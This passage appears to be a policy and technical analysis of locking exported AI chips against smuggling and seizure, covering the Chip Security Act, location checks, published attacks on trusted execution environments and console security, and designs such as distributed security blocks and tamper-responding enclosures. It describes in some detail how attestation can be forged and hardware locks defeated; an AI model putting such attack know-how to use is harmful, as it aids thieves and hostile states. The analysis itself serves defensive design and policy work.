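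To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would catch. Physical inspections never caught more chips per dollar than timed replies. This result held across all the assumptions simulated, though a simulation can only cover the conditions its designers thought of. CSET would keep inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

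Feldgoise also warned that timed replies have serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond.

A chip also cannot reply to a location check if it has no power or network connection. A silent chip may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or stored as a spare. Suppose a million chips have been exported, and in a given week 20,000 are silent for innocent reasons and 1,000 because smugglers have taken them offline. Only one in 21 silent chips would then be a smuggled one. Repeating the check would clear chips that were offline for a few days, but someone would have to inspect the spares in person.

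CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and to raise smugglers' costs, because smugglers would have to spend money on getting round them. Feldgoise called the size of the deterrent effect "unknowable". In the earlier formula, where an attack is worthwhile if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, these benefits affect *p* and *C* but not *V*, because the chip is still worth as much to whoever ends up with it.

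### What happened to the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. It also required the department to study further security measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department would have had to make any measure it judged appropriate compulsory within two years of finishing the study. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* took this to include a kill switch or a deliberate loss of performance. The bill could therefore have led to a compulsory lock on exported chips if Congress had passed it in this form.

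The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Chip Security Act*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, listed a provision to ensure that the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding similar text to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The table compares this text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), with Cotton's original.

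| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Audits, company statements, timed replies or another approved method |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Exporters must make them | Commerce may demand them |
| Deadline for the study of stronger measures | One year | Two years |
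| Ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips function | Part of the study | No longer listed |
| If the study finds a suitable measure | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require one |

The June text therefore still rules out a kill-switch mandate. Nothing in it may be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device stop working or behave differently when it leaves a permitted area. The clause bans neither feature and leaves the department's powers under other export laws unchanged. Those powers might allow the department to require such a feature as a condition of a particular export licence, though a company would probably contest it.

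Under another clause, the Act does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Checks without such changes would have to rely on the keys in existing chips, however well the hardware protects them.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that stronger measures might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. She also objects that the Act only requires audits to be "periodic". Nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at very short notice, so that nobody can hide things before they arrive.

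By mid-July the bill and two others on chip exports to China were in a package of changes to the Senate's version of the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Support grew in November, after press reports about Nvidia's close ties to Megaspeed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist that month, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. One of them was Hakeem Jeffries, whom *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) described as poised to become Speaker in January.

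On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. People familiar with the talks told the reporter Maggie Eastland that all three bills had undergone "minimal changes", so the kill-switch clause has probably survived. The negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress had not voted on it, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

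### The industry's objections

Nvidia and other members of an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly not technically feasible. But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable.

Nvidia's own products also suggest that tracking is feasible. In December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a data-centre management tool that can estimate the location of chips using network delays and data the chips report about themselves. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. Nvidia said it aimed to help fight "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia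 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia had not set a starting date.

Fleet Intelligence is much weaker than a lock because customers install the software themselves, and whoever controls the servers could presumably remove it. Before the November announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the tool.

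Some critics worry about surveillance and hacking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that compulsory security mechanisms could create new weaknesses in the chips. Supporters say that a timed reply reveals almost nothing about a chip's work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of a problem. That is how the process would normally work, but the June text also lets the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

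The most important objection for seizure is that a chip's location does not show who controls or uses it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a processor in Singapore. It might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The US government has started to address this separately, with an interim rule in November 2026 on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. But the rule depends on knowing who the customer is, which a timed reply cannot establish.

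### China's complaint

In July 2025, less than three months after the Senate bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the American tracking bills had added to the suspicion. Nvidia replied with its blog post against kill switches.

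Transformer objected that timed location checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill did not require either. This is true of the basic requirement, but the Senate bill also ordered a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and it could have made those methods compulsory later. The bill's public text therefore gave Chinese officials a reason to worry about buying American chips, even if the H20 had no secret flaw.

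The reaction suggests that anyone who wants to lock chips against seizure could face resistance from foreign buyers, who may treat even a location check as a step towards remote control. A provision in the law ruling out a kill-switch requirement may reassure some of them, but Congress could repeal it after the chips were installed.

### After a seizure

A location check would not detect most takeovers by a host government, because the chips would stay in place. For example, a cluster in Abu Dhabi might exchange timed messages with a nearby server every day. If the replies took 1 millisecond before the authorities took over the building, they would still take 1 millisecond afterwards. An intruder who used the chips over a network would pass the check for the same reason.

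The June text of the Chip Security Act is about diversion to a "destination of concern", not a takeover. The term means a country under an American arms embargo or one that the Commerce Department adds to the list. The UAE is not under such an embargo. An American cloud company there might not need timed replies, because it could meet the requirement by regularly stating that its chips were accounted for and under its secure control. It could no longer truthfully say so after a takeover, but Washington would almost certainly learn of the takeover in other ways.

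A host government could also take over the checking server if it were in the same country, and make it report false response times. Moving the server abroad would protect it but make the check less precise. Abu Dhabi is about 430 km from Bahrain, so a chip there would take at least 4.3 milliseconds to reply to a server in Bahrain. A reply in that time would show only that the chip was within 430 km of Bahrain, an area that includes part of the Iranian coast. A second server in Muscat would narrow the area to where the two circles overlap, but slow connections would widen it again.

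An invading army that shipped the chips home could leave them offline. Training a model does not require an outside connection, so the chips would keep working without responding to location checks. Thieves and smugglers could do the same. A missing response might be the first sign that a few chips had left a warehouse, which could help the police, but it would not make the stolen chips any less useful.

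A location check can stop a thief from using a chip only if the chip must pass the check to keep running. An authority could, for example, issue usage licences only to chips that had just sent a fast enough signed reply. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, so the authority would refuse its next licence and the chip would stop when the current one expired. The same would happen if the smuggler kept the chip offline. With expiring licences alone, the authority has to learn of a theft before it stops signing, and the location check would remove that need. It would not stop a quiet takeover in Abu Dhabi, because the chips there would keep replying quickly.

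The combination would also add a way for honest owners to lose the use of their chips. If cable damage forced messages onto a longer route, a chip that had never left its rack could appear too far away and lose its licence. The authority could accept slower replies in an emergency, but a smuggler could then move a chip farther away and still pass the check.

IAPS treated remote locking of chips in forbidden places as a future step, since chips would first need separate on-chip mechanisms. The Chip Security Act is unlikely to lead to such locks. The June text specifies that the Act does not direct the government to require kill switches or geofencing, and a chip that loses its licence when it leaves a permitted area is geofenced. An owner who wanted such a lock would have to persuade the chipmaker to build it, and the largest chipmaker has publicly opposed kill switches.

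## How physical attacks have broken chip security

Usage licences and location checks work after a seizure only if the chip can protect its secret data and keep running the checks while someone takes it apart. An army or a host government would have months, a laboratory and plenty of chips to practise on. Someone who captured 100,000 identical chips could ruin 1,000 in experiments and still have 99% left.

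Researchers have spent years attacking two kinds of hardware similar to a locked AI chip: server processors that sign attestations, and games consoles that run only approved software. No maker is known to sell a locked AI chip, so researchers have not had one to attack.

### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari sorts potential chip attackers into three tiers. The lowest tier is commercial actors, such as a company that wants to avoid licence fees. They mostly look for mistakes in software and firmware, and Ansari thinks signed firmware and a strict check at start-up can in principle stop them. The middle tier is well-funded groups without state backing. They can buy equipment that works out a key from a chip's power use, or that disturbs the voltage so that the chip makes a mistake while checking a licence. The top tier is states with laboratories that can open a chip, read signals from its wiring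 and even alter its circuits.

Most thieves and smugglers would fall into the lower two tiers. A host government or an invading army belongs in the top one if it has such a laboratory, or an ally that does. The H100's existing security features would not help much against either. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, Nvidia meant them for clouds where several customers share the hardware, and they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processor, is the type of accelerator Nvidia makes.)

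Ansari is still fairly optimistic that a lock could hold against a state, because laboratory attacks "do not scale". A state could open and alter a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be "economically implausible". This is probably the best reason for optimism, and it depends on the attacker having to repeat the work for every chip. A break that has to be worked out only once may be very hard to find, but it then opens every chip of the same design with little further effort.

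Ansari mentions that a single attack could compromise a whole production run if a state inserted a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture. Few groups that seize chips could arrange that, but a laboratory that took apart a handful of captured chips might find a design flaw that all the others share.

### The 2025 attacks on server processors

An accelerator sits in a server alongside ordinary processors (CPUs), usually from Intel or AMD. Many of these CPUs offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the CPU encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Cloud customers use TEEs for sensitive work on rented machines and rely on attestation to confirm the protection is on. Intel's versions are SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's is SEV-SNP.

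In autumn 2025, two academic teams published three attacks on these products. Each used a small device placed between the CPU and its memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Universities | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
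| Generation of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| What it broke | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Nvidia's attestation | No effect reported | No effect reported | Researchers passed it without protection |

The attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a partial remedy, explains that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same output as long as the key stays the same. If a CPU always encrypted "yes" as "K7" at one address, an eavesdropper who saw "K7" there twice would know that the answer was the same both times, without being able to decode it. Enough of these repetitions can reveal a secret key.

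Such attacks used to be expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone monitoring a processor's memory traffic could break a TEE's confidentiality. Later researchers priced the setup at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their setup for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, and they think a hobbyist could do the same. Groups other than states could therefore carry out this kind of attack on chips they seize.

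The attacks were also fast. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a key that signs Intel's attestations. The researchers used the key to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain project, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the machine's operating system. That is an obstacle for a dishonest repairman, but someone who had seized the server could install their own operating system.

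KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government with brief access to a server could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving any trace. Ansari would settle for hardware on which a state's attack leaves evidence for inspectors, but current servers may not meet even that standard.

TEE.fail affected Nvidia indirectly, without extracting any key from an Nvidia chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks a protected AI server using two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the accelerator. Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, which let them present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running work with no protection.

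This matters most for a quiet takeover. A host government that controlled a data centre in Abu Dhabi could put such devices in the servers and run its own jobs. An owner in California would keep receiving valid reports that the servers were running approved software, and so would have no reason to stop the licences.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to withstand these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that it does not cover physical attacks of this type, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the DDR5 platforms concerned. For Battering RAM, Intel recommended an extra integrity check that some newer processors offer. But according to Chuang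 and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing CPUs with an update.

The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines, but after a seizure the attacker has physical control of them. The attacks are good evidence that today's server security would not survive capture, but weaker evidence about what a chipmaker could do if it designed for capture from the start. Intel once sold consumer processors whose encryption changed with every write, and they resisted this kind of attack. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued them, partly because of performance, and calls waiting for a robust hardware fix "not realistic as of 2026".

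As a stopgap, some blockchain projects now accept attestations only from machines in known, secure data centres, or from an approved list of individual CPUs. After a seizure, the owner could remove the captured machines from such a list. This would stop the machines from obtaining new secrets, but not from computing.

Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan server processors, released in 2021. AMD had designed the system so that old firmware could not pass for new. The processor repeatedly scrambles the root secret with a one-way function and gives older firmware a key that has gone through more rounds. Suppose version 5 gets its key after one round and version 4 after two. Someone who breaks version 4 can scramble its key again to get version 3's, but cannot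 unscramble it to get version 5's. However, someone who has the root secret can compute the keys for all versions.

An attacker could therefore run old, flawed firmware and sign a report stating that the firmware is the latest version. This would deceive a licensing authority that required up-to-date firmware.

### Attacks on accelerators

Researchers have published far less about physical attacks on AI accelerators. Nobody appears to have published a way to extract the secret key from an H100 or make one run unsigned firmware. This may be because the chip resists attack well, but researchers also have a good reason not to try, since they would have to ruin several chips at about $30,000 each. They also have less to unlock on a chip without a usage licence.

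Even new security schemes tend to assume that the accelerator is secure. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about an AI model to outsiders, relies on the H100's attestation. It assumes the GPU's hardware is sound and excludes from its threat model attackers who tap the memory or physically swap one GPU for another.

The 2025 devices would not work on an H100's own memory without major changes. They plug into the slots that hold a server's removable memory modules. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the connections. That should make the attack considerably harder, though a state laboratory could probably attempt it.

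The most relevant attack of 2026, *GPUBreach*, used software to exploit Rowhammer, an effect in which very frequent access to one part of a memory chip changes data stored next to it. It let an attacker who could already run programs on an Nvidia GPU read and alter all of the GPU's memory. In a test on 1,000 key exchanges by another program, the attacker recovered the full private key in 44 of them.

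The researchers tested this on a single desktop or workstation GPU. Accelerators such as the H100 use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them. GPUBreach also did not extract the chip's attestation key or defeat its firmware check. The attack mainly concerns intruders who share a GPU with its rightful users. But it suggests that a lock should not keep its licence meter in the GPU's ordinary memory, where an attacker might increase the remaining allowance.

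### What a stolen key can do

A thief who copies a chip's attestation key can lie about which chip is answering, what software it runs and, with a computer in the right place, where it is. The thief still cannot sign a licence, because that requires the authority's private key, which is never stored on the chip. In the toy example, a laboratory that read every bit on the chip would find the public numbers 3 and 33 and the chip's own attestation key, but not the authority's private 7.

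This protection depends on using separate keys to make and check a licence. Some simpler systems use one secret for both. If all chips shared such a secret, anyone who extracted it from one chip could write licences for all the others.

A stolen attestation key could still help a smuggler get a real licence by deception. If the authority licensed only chips that pass a location check, the smuggler could pass the check with a copy of the key, then send the licence to the real chip in Shenzhen.

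The deception should fail after an open seizure, because the authority would refuse licences for every chip in the captured building. But for this to work, each licence would need to name the chip it is for. If a licence were only a signature on a nonce, the seizer could submit a nonce from a captured chip under the identity of a chip the owner still trusted, such as one in Texas whose key someone had stolen.

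A seizer who cannot forge or obtain a licence can instead try to stop the chip from checking for one. The authority's key could then be useless even if it remained secure. Games consoles provide the best public record of this kind of attack.

### How long games consoles held out

Console makers have much the same problem as an owner whose AI chips have been seized. They sell a machine that should run only software they have signed, and the buyer can work on it for years. Pirates and hobbyists want to get around the restriction.

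The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017. About 13 months later, in April 2018, the researcher Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched published a way to run unapproved software on it. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) reported that the flaw affected every console then in existence. HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit* put that number at around 15 million.

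The flaw was in the console's Nvidia processor, the Tegra X1. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, traces it to a mistake in the permanent start-up program that acts as the chip's root of trust. The mistake let an attacker bypass the signature check without stealing Nintendo's signing key.

Nvidia could not repair the chips it had already sold, because nobody can alter a root of trust. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, the company could make small corrections only before a device left the factory. New consoles could get the fix, but the first 15 million remained vulnerable. The same flaw was in all of Nvidia's Tegra chips before the X2 generation.

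Temkin told Nvidia and Nintendo about the flaw before publishing it. A government that found a similar flaw in captured accelerators would presumably keep it secret, so the maker could keep selling chips with the same flaw.

The Xbox One's security lasted much longer than the Switch's. Microsoft released the console in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware security for over 12 years (Pure Xbox, 2026), until security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse conference in 2026. Like the Switch attack, Bliss targets the permanent start-up program, and Microsoft cannot patch the consoles it affects. Bliss works by disturbing the chip's power supply at exactly the right moments, whereas the Switch attack exploited a programming mistake.

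Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, notes that Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to find those moments because he could not see what was happening inside the machine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the search at roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts. Anyone can automate the restarts, so the search took patience more than money. A state with 35,000 captured chips could run many such searches at once.

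Bliss is also less useful than the Switch flaw. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One’s Boot ROM* adds that the attack requires soldering and other changes to each console's circuit board, and that the later One S and One X are unaffected.

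AI chips stay in service for about four years. A lock as good as the Xbox One's would last about three times that long, while one like the Switch's would fail in the second year. Two consoles are far too few to predict which outcome is more likely. The Switch used an Nvidia chip, but it was older and much cheaper than the H100, and Nvidia has had years to learn from the mistake.

Consoles may also make locks look stronger than they are. Gaasedelen and Temkin did not have the budget of an intelligence agency. Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which removed one reason to attack the console. The dates are also those of public disclosure, so someone may have broken the locks earlier. On the other hand, a console maker must keep the price to a few hundred dollars, while an accelerator that sells for $30,000 could include much more expensive protection.

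### Unlocking 100,000 chips

The work of unlocking a captured cluster is roughly *F* + *N* × *c*, where *F* is the work of finding the attack, *N* is the number of chips, and *c* is the work of repeating the attack on each chip. With 100,000 chips, *c* usually matters far more than *F*. A government would get much more from an attack that takes a minute per chip, even if it took several years to find, than from one that takes a week per chip and was found in an afternoon.

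The table applies this to the breaks with known results. None of them is a break of a licence lock on an accelerator.

| Break | Time from release to publication | What it applies to | Work on each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | 13 months | Every console then sold | Brief hands-on access |
| Xbox One | Over 12 years | The original model | Soldering and changes to the circuit board |
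| TEE.fail | Under 3 years for the oldest Intel chips concerned | Recent Intel and AMD server processors | A device in each server attacked |
| AMD Milan root secret | About 5 years | Milan server processors | Software only |

The Switch flaw is the clearest example of a one-off break. Someone still has to handle every console, but the difficult work is already done. The Xbox attack is closer to a per-chip break, although most of Gaasedelen's work does not need repeating either. The Milan attack is harder to classify because each processor has its own secret, which the attacker must extract separately, but a program can do that across a whole data centre overnight. A break that needs only software is therefore almost as dangerous as a one-off break, even if each chip has a different secret.

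The number of keys a TEE.fail attacker must extract depends on how carefully the recipient checks the machines' reports. Chuang and colleagues point out that one leaked Intel key can sign false reports for any CPU. If a remote user accepts a report from any genuine Intel machine, one extracted key is enough for a whole data centre. An authority that kept a list of individual machines would notice if 10,000 servers shared one identity, so the attacker would have to extract a key for each server.

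Even that might not take long. H100 servers usually hold eight accelerators, so 100,000 chips would sit in 12,500 servers. If WireTap's 45 minutes covered all the work on a server, the job would take 9,375 hours, less than a year's work for five technicians. The "economically implausible" attacks Ansari has in mind are much slower. If each chip took 40 hours of laboratory work, 100,000 chips would take four million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 skilled people with very expensive machines.

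A seizer may not need all the chips, though. The Carnegie researchers estimate that tens of thousands are enough for nuclear weapons modelling. Unlocking 20,000 chips at 40 hours each would take 400 people one year, which a large state could probably manage if it wanted the computing badly enough. At one hour each, ten people could do it in the same time. A lock that forces the attacker to work on every chip separately is therefore much better than one with a shared flaw, but it will stop a state only if the work on each chip is also slow or likely to destroy the chip.

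## Chips designed to stay locked in an attacker's hands

Two designs aim to make unlocking a captured chip slow or destructive. One spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, so an attacker has to defeat them one after another. The other seals the chip in an enclosure that erases its keys or wrecks the chip when someone breaks in.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The first design, from Petrie's 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, would put thousands of security blocks in the accelerator. Each block is a small circuit that controls a piece of logic the chip needs, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If a block does not have permission, the logic it controls stops working, and the chip's results become useless.

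Each block runs the nonce method on its own. The chip collects the blocks' nonces, and the authority signs a separate licence for each block. A block's usage allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises by a fixed amount with each valid licence, and falls by one with every operation the block controls. The block stops whenever its allowance is zero.

Because the chips lock when they lose power, an army that unplugs them and carries them away cannot use them until the authority licenses every block again. This protection does not need a battery, a sensor or a decision by a retreating owner. A laboratory has to switch a chip off before cutting it open, so it also starts with a locked chip.

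The design is weaker if the power stays on, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. A host government could leave captured chips running but idle for weeks while its engineers prepared, then use the remaining allowance for any job. A clock on the chip would prevent this. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using one to make licences expire after a set time, though the clock would need its own protection and a power source.

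The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates of roughly four transistors each, and a simple random number generator needs about 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari thinks 40,000 "appears tight". Makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found that they need extra circuitry to resist voltage glitches and to avoid leaking secrets through power use. Leaks matter less here because a block that only checks signatures holds no secret, which also makes the design immune to the kind of key extraction that researchers carried out on Intel's processors. Protection against glitches would still make the blocks bigger, but even at four times the size they would take up only 2% of the chip, which a chipmaker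 could probably accept.

### What an attacker would have to do

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs only one way in. Petrie argues that thousands of separate locks reverse this, because the attacker has to get past all of them without damaging the chip.

If an attacker can defeat any one block 99.9% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks on a chip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who tried this on 100,000 captured chips could expect to unlock four or five.

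That result depends heavily on the attacker's success rate and the number of blocks:

| Success rate against one block | Chance of unlocking a chip with 1,000 blocks | Chance with 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

Petrie assumes 10,000 blocks when showing how little space they need, but 1,000 when estimating how many licences the system would issue. With 1,000 blocks, the attacker with a 99.9% success rate would unlock more than a third of the chips. But each block sends out a 16-byte nonce, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send about 160 kilobytes for every round of licences, which would add to the worry about leaks from air-gapped data centres.

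It is also unclear whether an attacker would need to defeat every block. Petrie writes in one place that they would have to get round "every single security block" and in another that they would have to disable the majority. Disabling a majority would be far easier. If a bare majority of 10,000 blocks were enough, an attacker with a 51% success rate per block would unlock the chip about 98% of the time.

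How much of the chip an attacker could use after unlocking only some of the blocks probably depends on where the blocks are. Chipmakers already sell large chips with a few faulty cores switched off, and software avoids those cores. If each block controlled one core, an attacker who unlocked 80% of the blocks might be able to use 80% of the chip. Blocks on routes that all data must use would be much harder to avoid. Petrie recommends checking the layout to make sure every path passes through several blocks.

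The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt at each block. That is reasonable for physical changes, because a mistake can ruin the chip. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rebuilds a chip's wiring at microscopic scale. Petrie proposes putting the lock's transistors right beside the ones they control, so that a careless cut destroys both. Petrie also notes that the most common focused ion beam machines are too coarse for the smallest features of current AI chips.

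Even an operator who made no mistakes would need 69 days of machine time per chip, assuming 10,000 edits at ten minutes each. Unlocking 20,000 chips, enough for nuclear weapons modelling, within a year would take about 3,800 machines working day and night, which would be beyond nearly any attacker, including most states.

A voltage glitch is different because the attacker can usually try again. An attacker who could reliably trick a block into adding to its allowance, at one second per block, would get through 10,000 blocks in under three hours. They would have to repeat this after every power cut and whenever the allowance ran out, but could automate the work. Petrie suggests circuits that detect a glitch and reset the allowance to zero, and checks at random moments so that one glitch cannot fool many blocks at once. Nobody has tested how well these would work on such a chip.

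### A flaw in every block

Adding more blocks gives little protection against a flaw they all share. For example, if cooling the chip made every block's random number generator repeat its output, an attacker who had kept one set of old licences could reuse it forever. If there is a 5% chance that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it, the lock has at least a 5% chance of failing, however many blocks the chip has. The same flaw would then unlock every other chip of that design, as happened with the Nintendo Switch.

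Petrie's remedy is to put several kinds of block on the same chip. The simplest variation is to lay out the same circuit in different ways. Some blocks could use other public-key methods, including ones meant to resist quantum computers. The paper also sketches three more radical alternatives:

- A block with no random number generator makes its nonce from its own identity number and a counter. The counter uses antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanent. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 of them. The high voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker might cut it off to stop the counter.
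- A block with no public-key cryptography shares a secret key with the authority. This guards against a breakthrough in breaking public keys, but it puts a secret back on the chip. Each block would need a different secret, so that reading one did not unlock the others.
- A block with no cryptography at all stores 10,000 random bits, and the authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block asks for 50 of those bits, chosen at random.

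Licences for the last kind gradually reveal the secret. Petrie allows for 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half its bits. An attacker who had collected them all would typically know 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. Trying all of the about 34 million combinations would take roughly a year at one per second. Guessing would take far longer on a newer chip, which would have revealed less. But every restart uses up a licence, so this kind of block suits only chips that seldom lose power.

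If a chip had three kinds of block, each with an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all three had one would be about 1 in 8,000. However, the same engineers would probably design all three with the same software, and could make the same mistake in each. Variety would still help a lot, but it would also increase the risk of disruption for honest owners, since a fault in any one kind of block could stop legitimate work.

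Designs could also vary from chip to chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building important parts from reconfigurable logic, so that an attack on one version unlocks only a fraction of the chips. If a captured data centre held four versions, the attacker would have to find four attacks to use all the chips.

Petrie mainly considers a secret, privately run project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly attacks the chips as the more ambitious case. A host government or invading army that seized chips would usually fall under that more ambitious case.

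### Enclosures that respond to tampering

The other approach protects the chip from outside. The best-known version is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), from Petrie and colleagues. A sealed enclosure would contain the accelerator and a smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the accelerator and could stop it if its licence ran out.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an arrangement in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. If the licence expired, the guarantee processor would block this data and the accelerator could not do its work. The enclosure is meant to stop an attacker from wiring round the guarantee processor.

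Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, because designers can concentrate their defences on a single boundary. But the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the accelerator.

The walls of the enclosure would contain a fine mesh of conducting wire. A circuit inside would constantly measure the mesh's electrical properties, such as its resistance, and a drill or probe that broke or moved a wire would change the reading. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes of temperature. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures changes in the echoes, though Petrie and Aarne note that the researchers behind one prototype had tested it only against metal probes.

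How a chip responds to tampering matters more for seizure than for most other uses. The mildest response is to erase the chip's secret keys. The chip could then no longer prove its identity or decrypt stored models, so their weights would be protected too. But the arithmetic circuits the seizer wants would be undamaged.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger response, which is to erase a key that the chip needs to start. For instance, the start-up firmware could be encrypted so that the chip could not read it without the key. But every chip of the same model may run the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock all their devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

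The surest response is to damage the chip permanently. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through it, or the chip could set thousands of antifuses so that its circuits no longer worked. More exotic ideas include acid, a material that expands and shatters the silicon, and nanothermite, a thin reactive layer that burns extremely hot. Capacitors could be added to existing boards, but antifuses have to be part of the chip from the start. Owners may be reluctant to accept any of these methods, and data centre insurers will probably have concerns about nanothermite.

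Tamper sensors also need power while the chip is unplugged, as it would be when an army moved it. A battery could supply that power, but an attacker could wait for it to die before opening the enclosure. If a dying battery triggered the tamper response, chips stored too long in a warehouse would destroy themselves.

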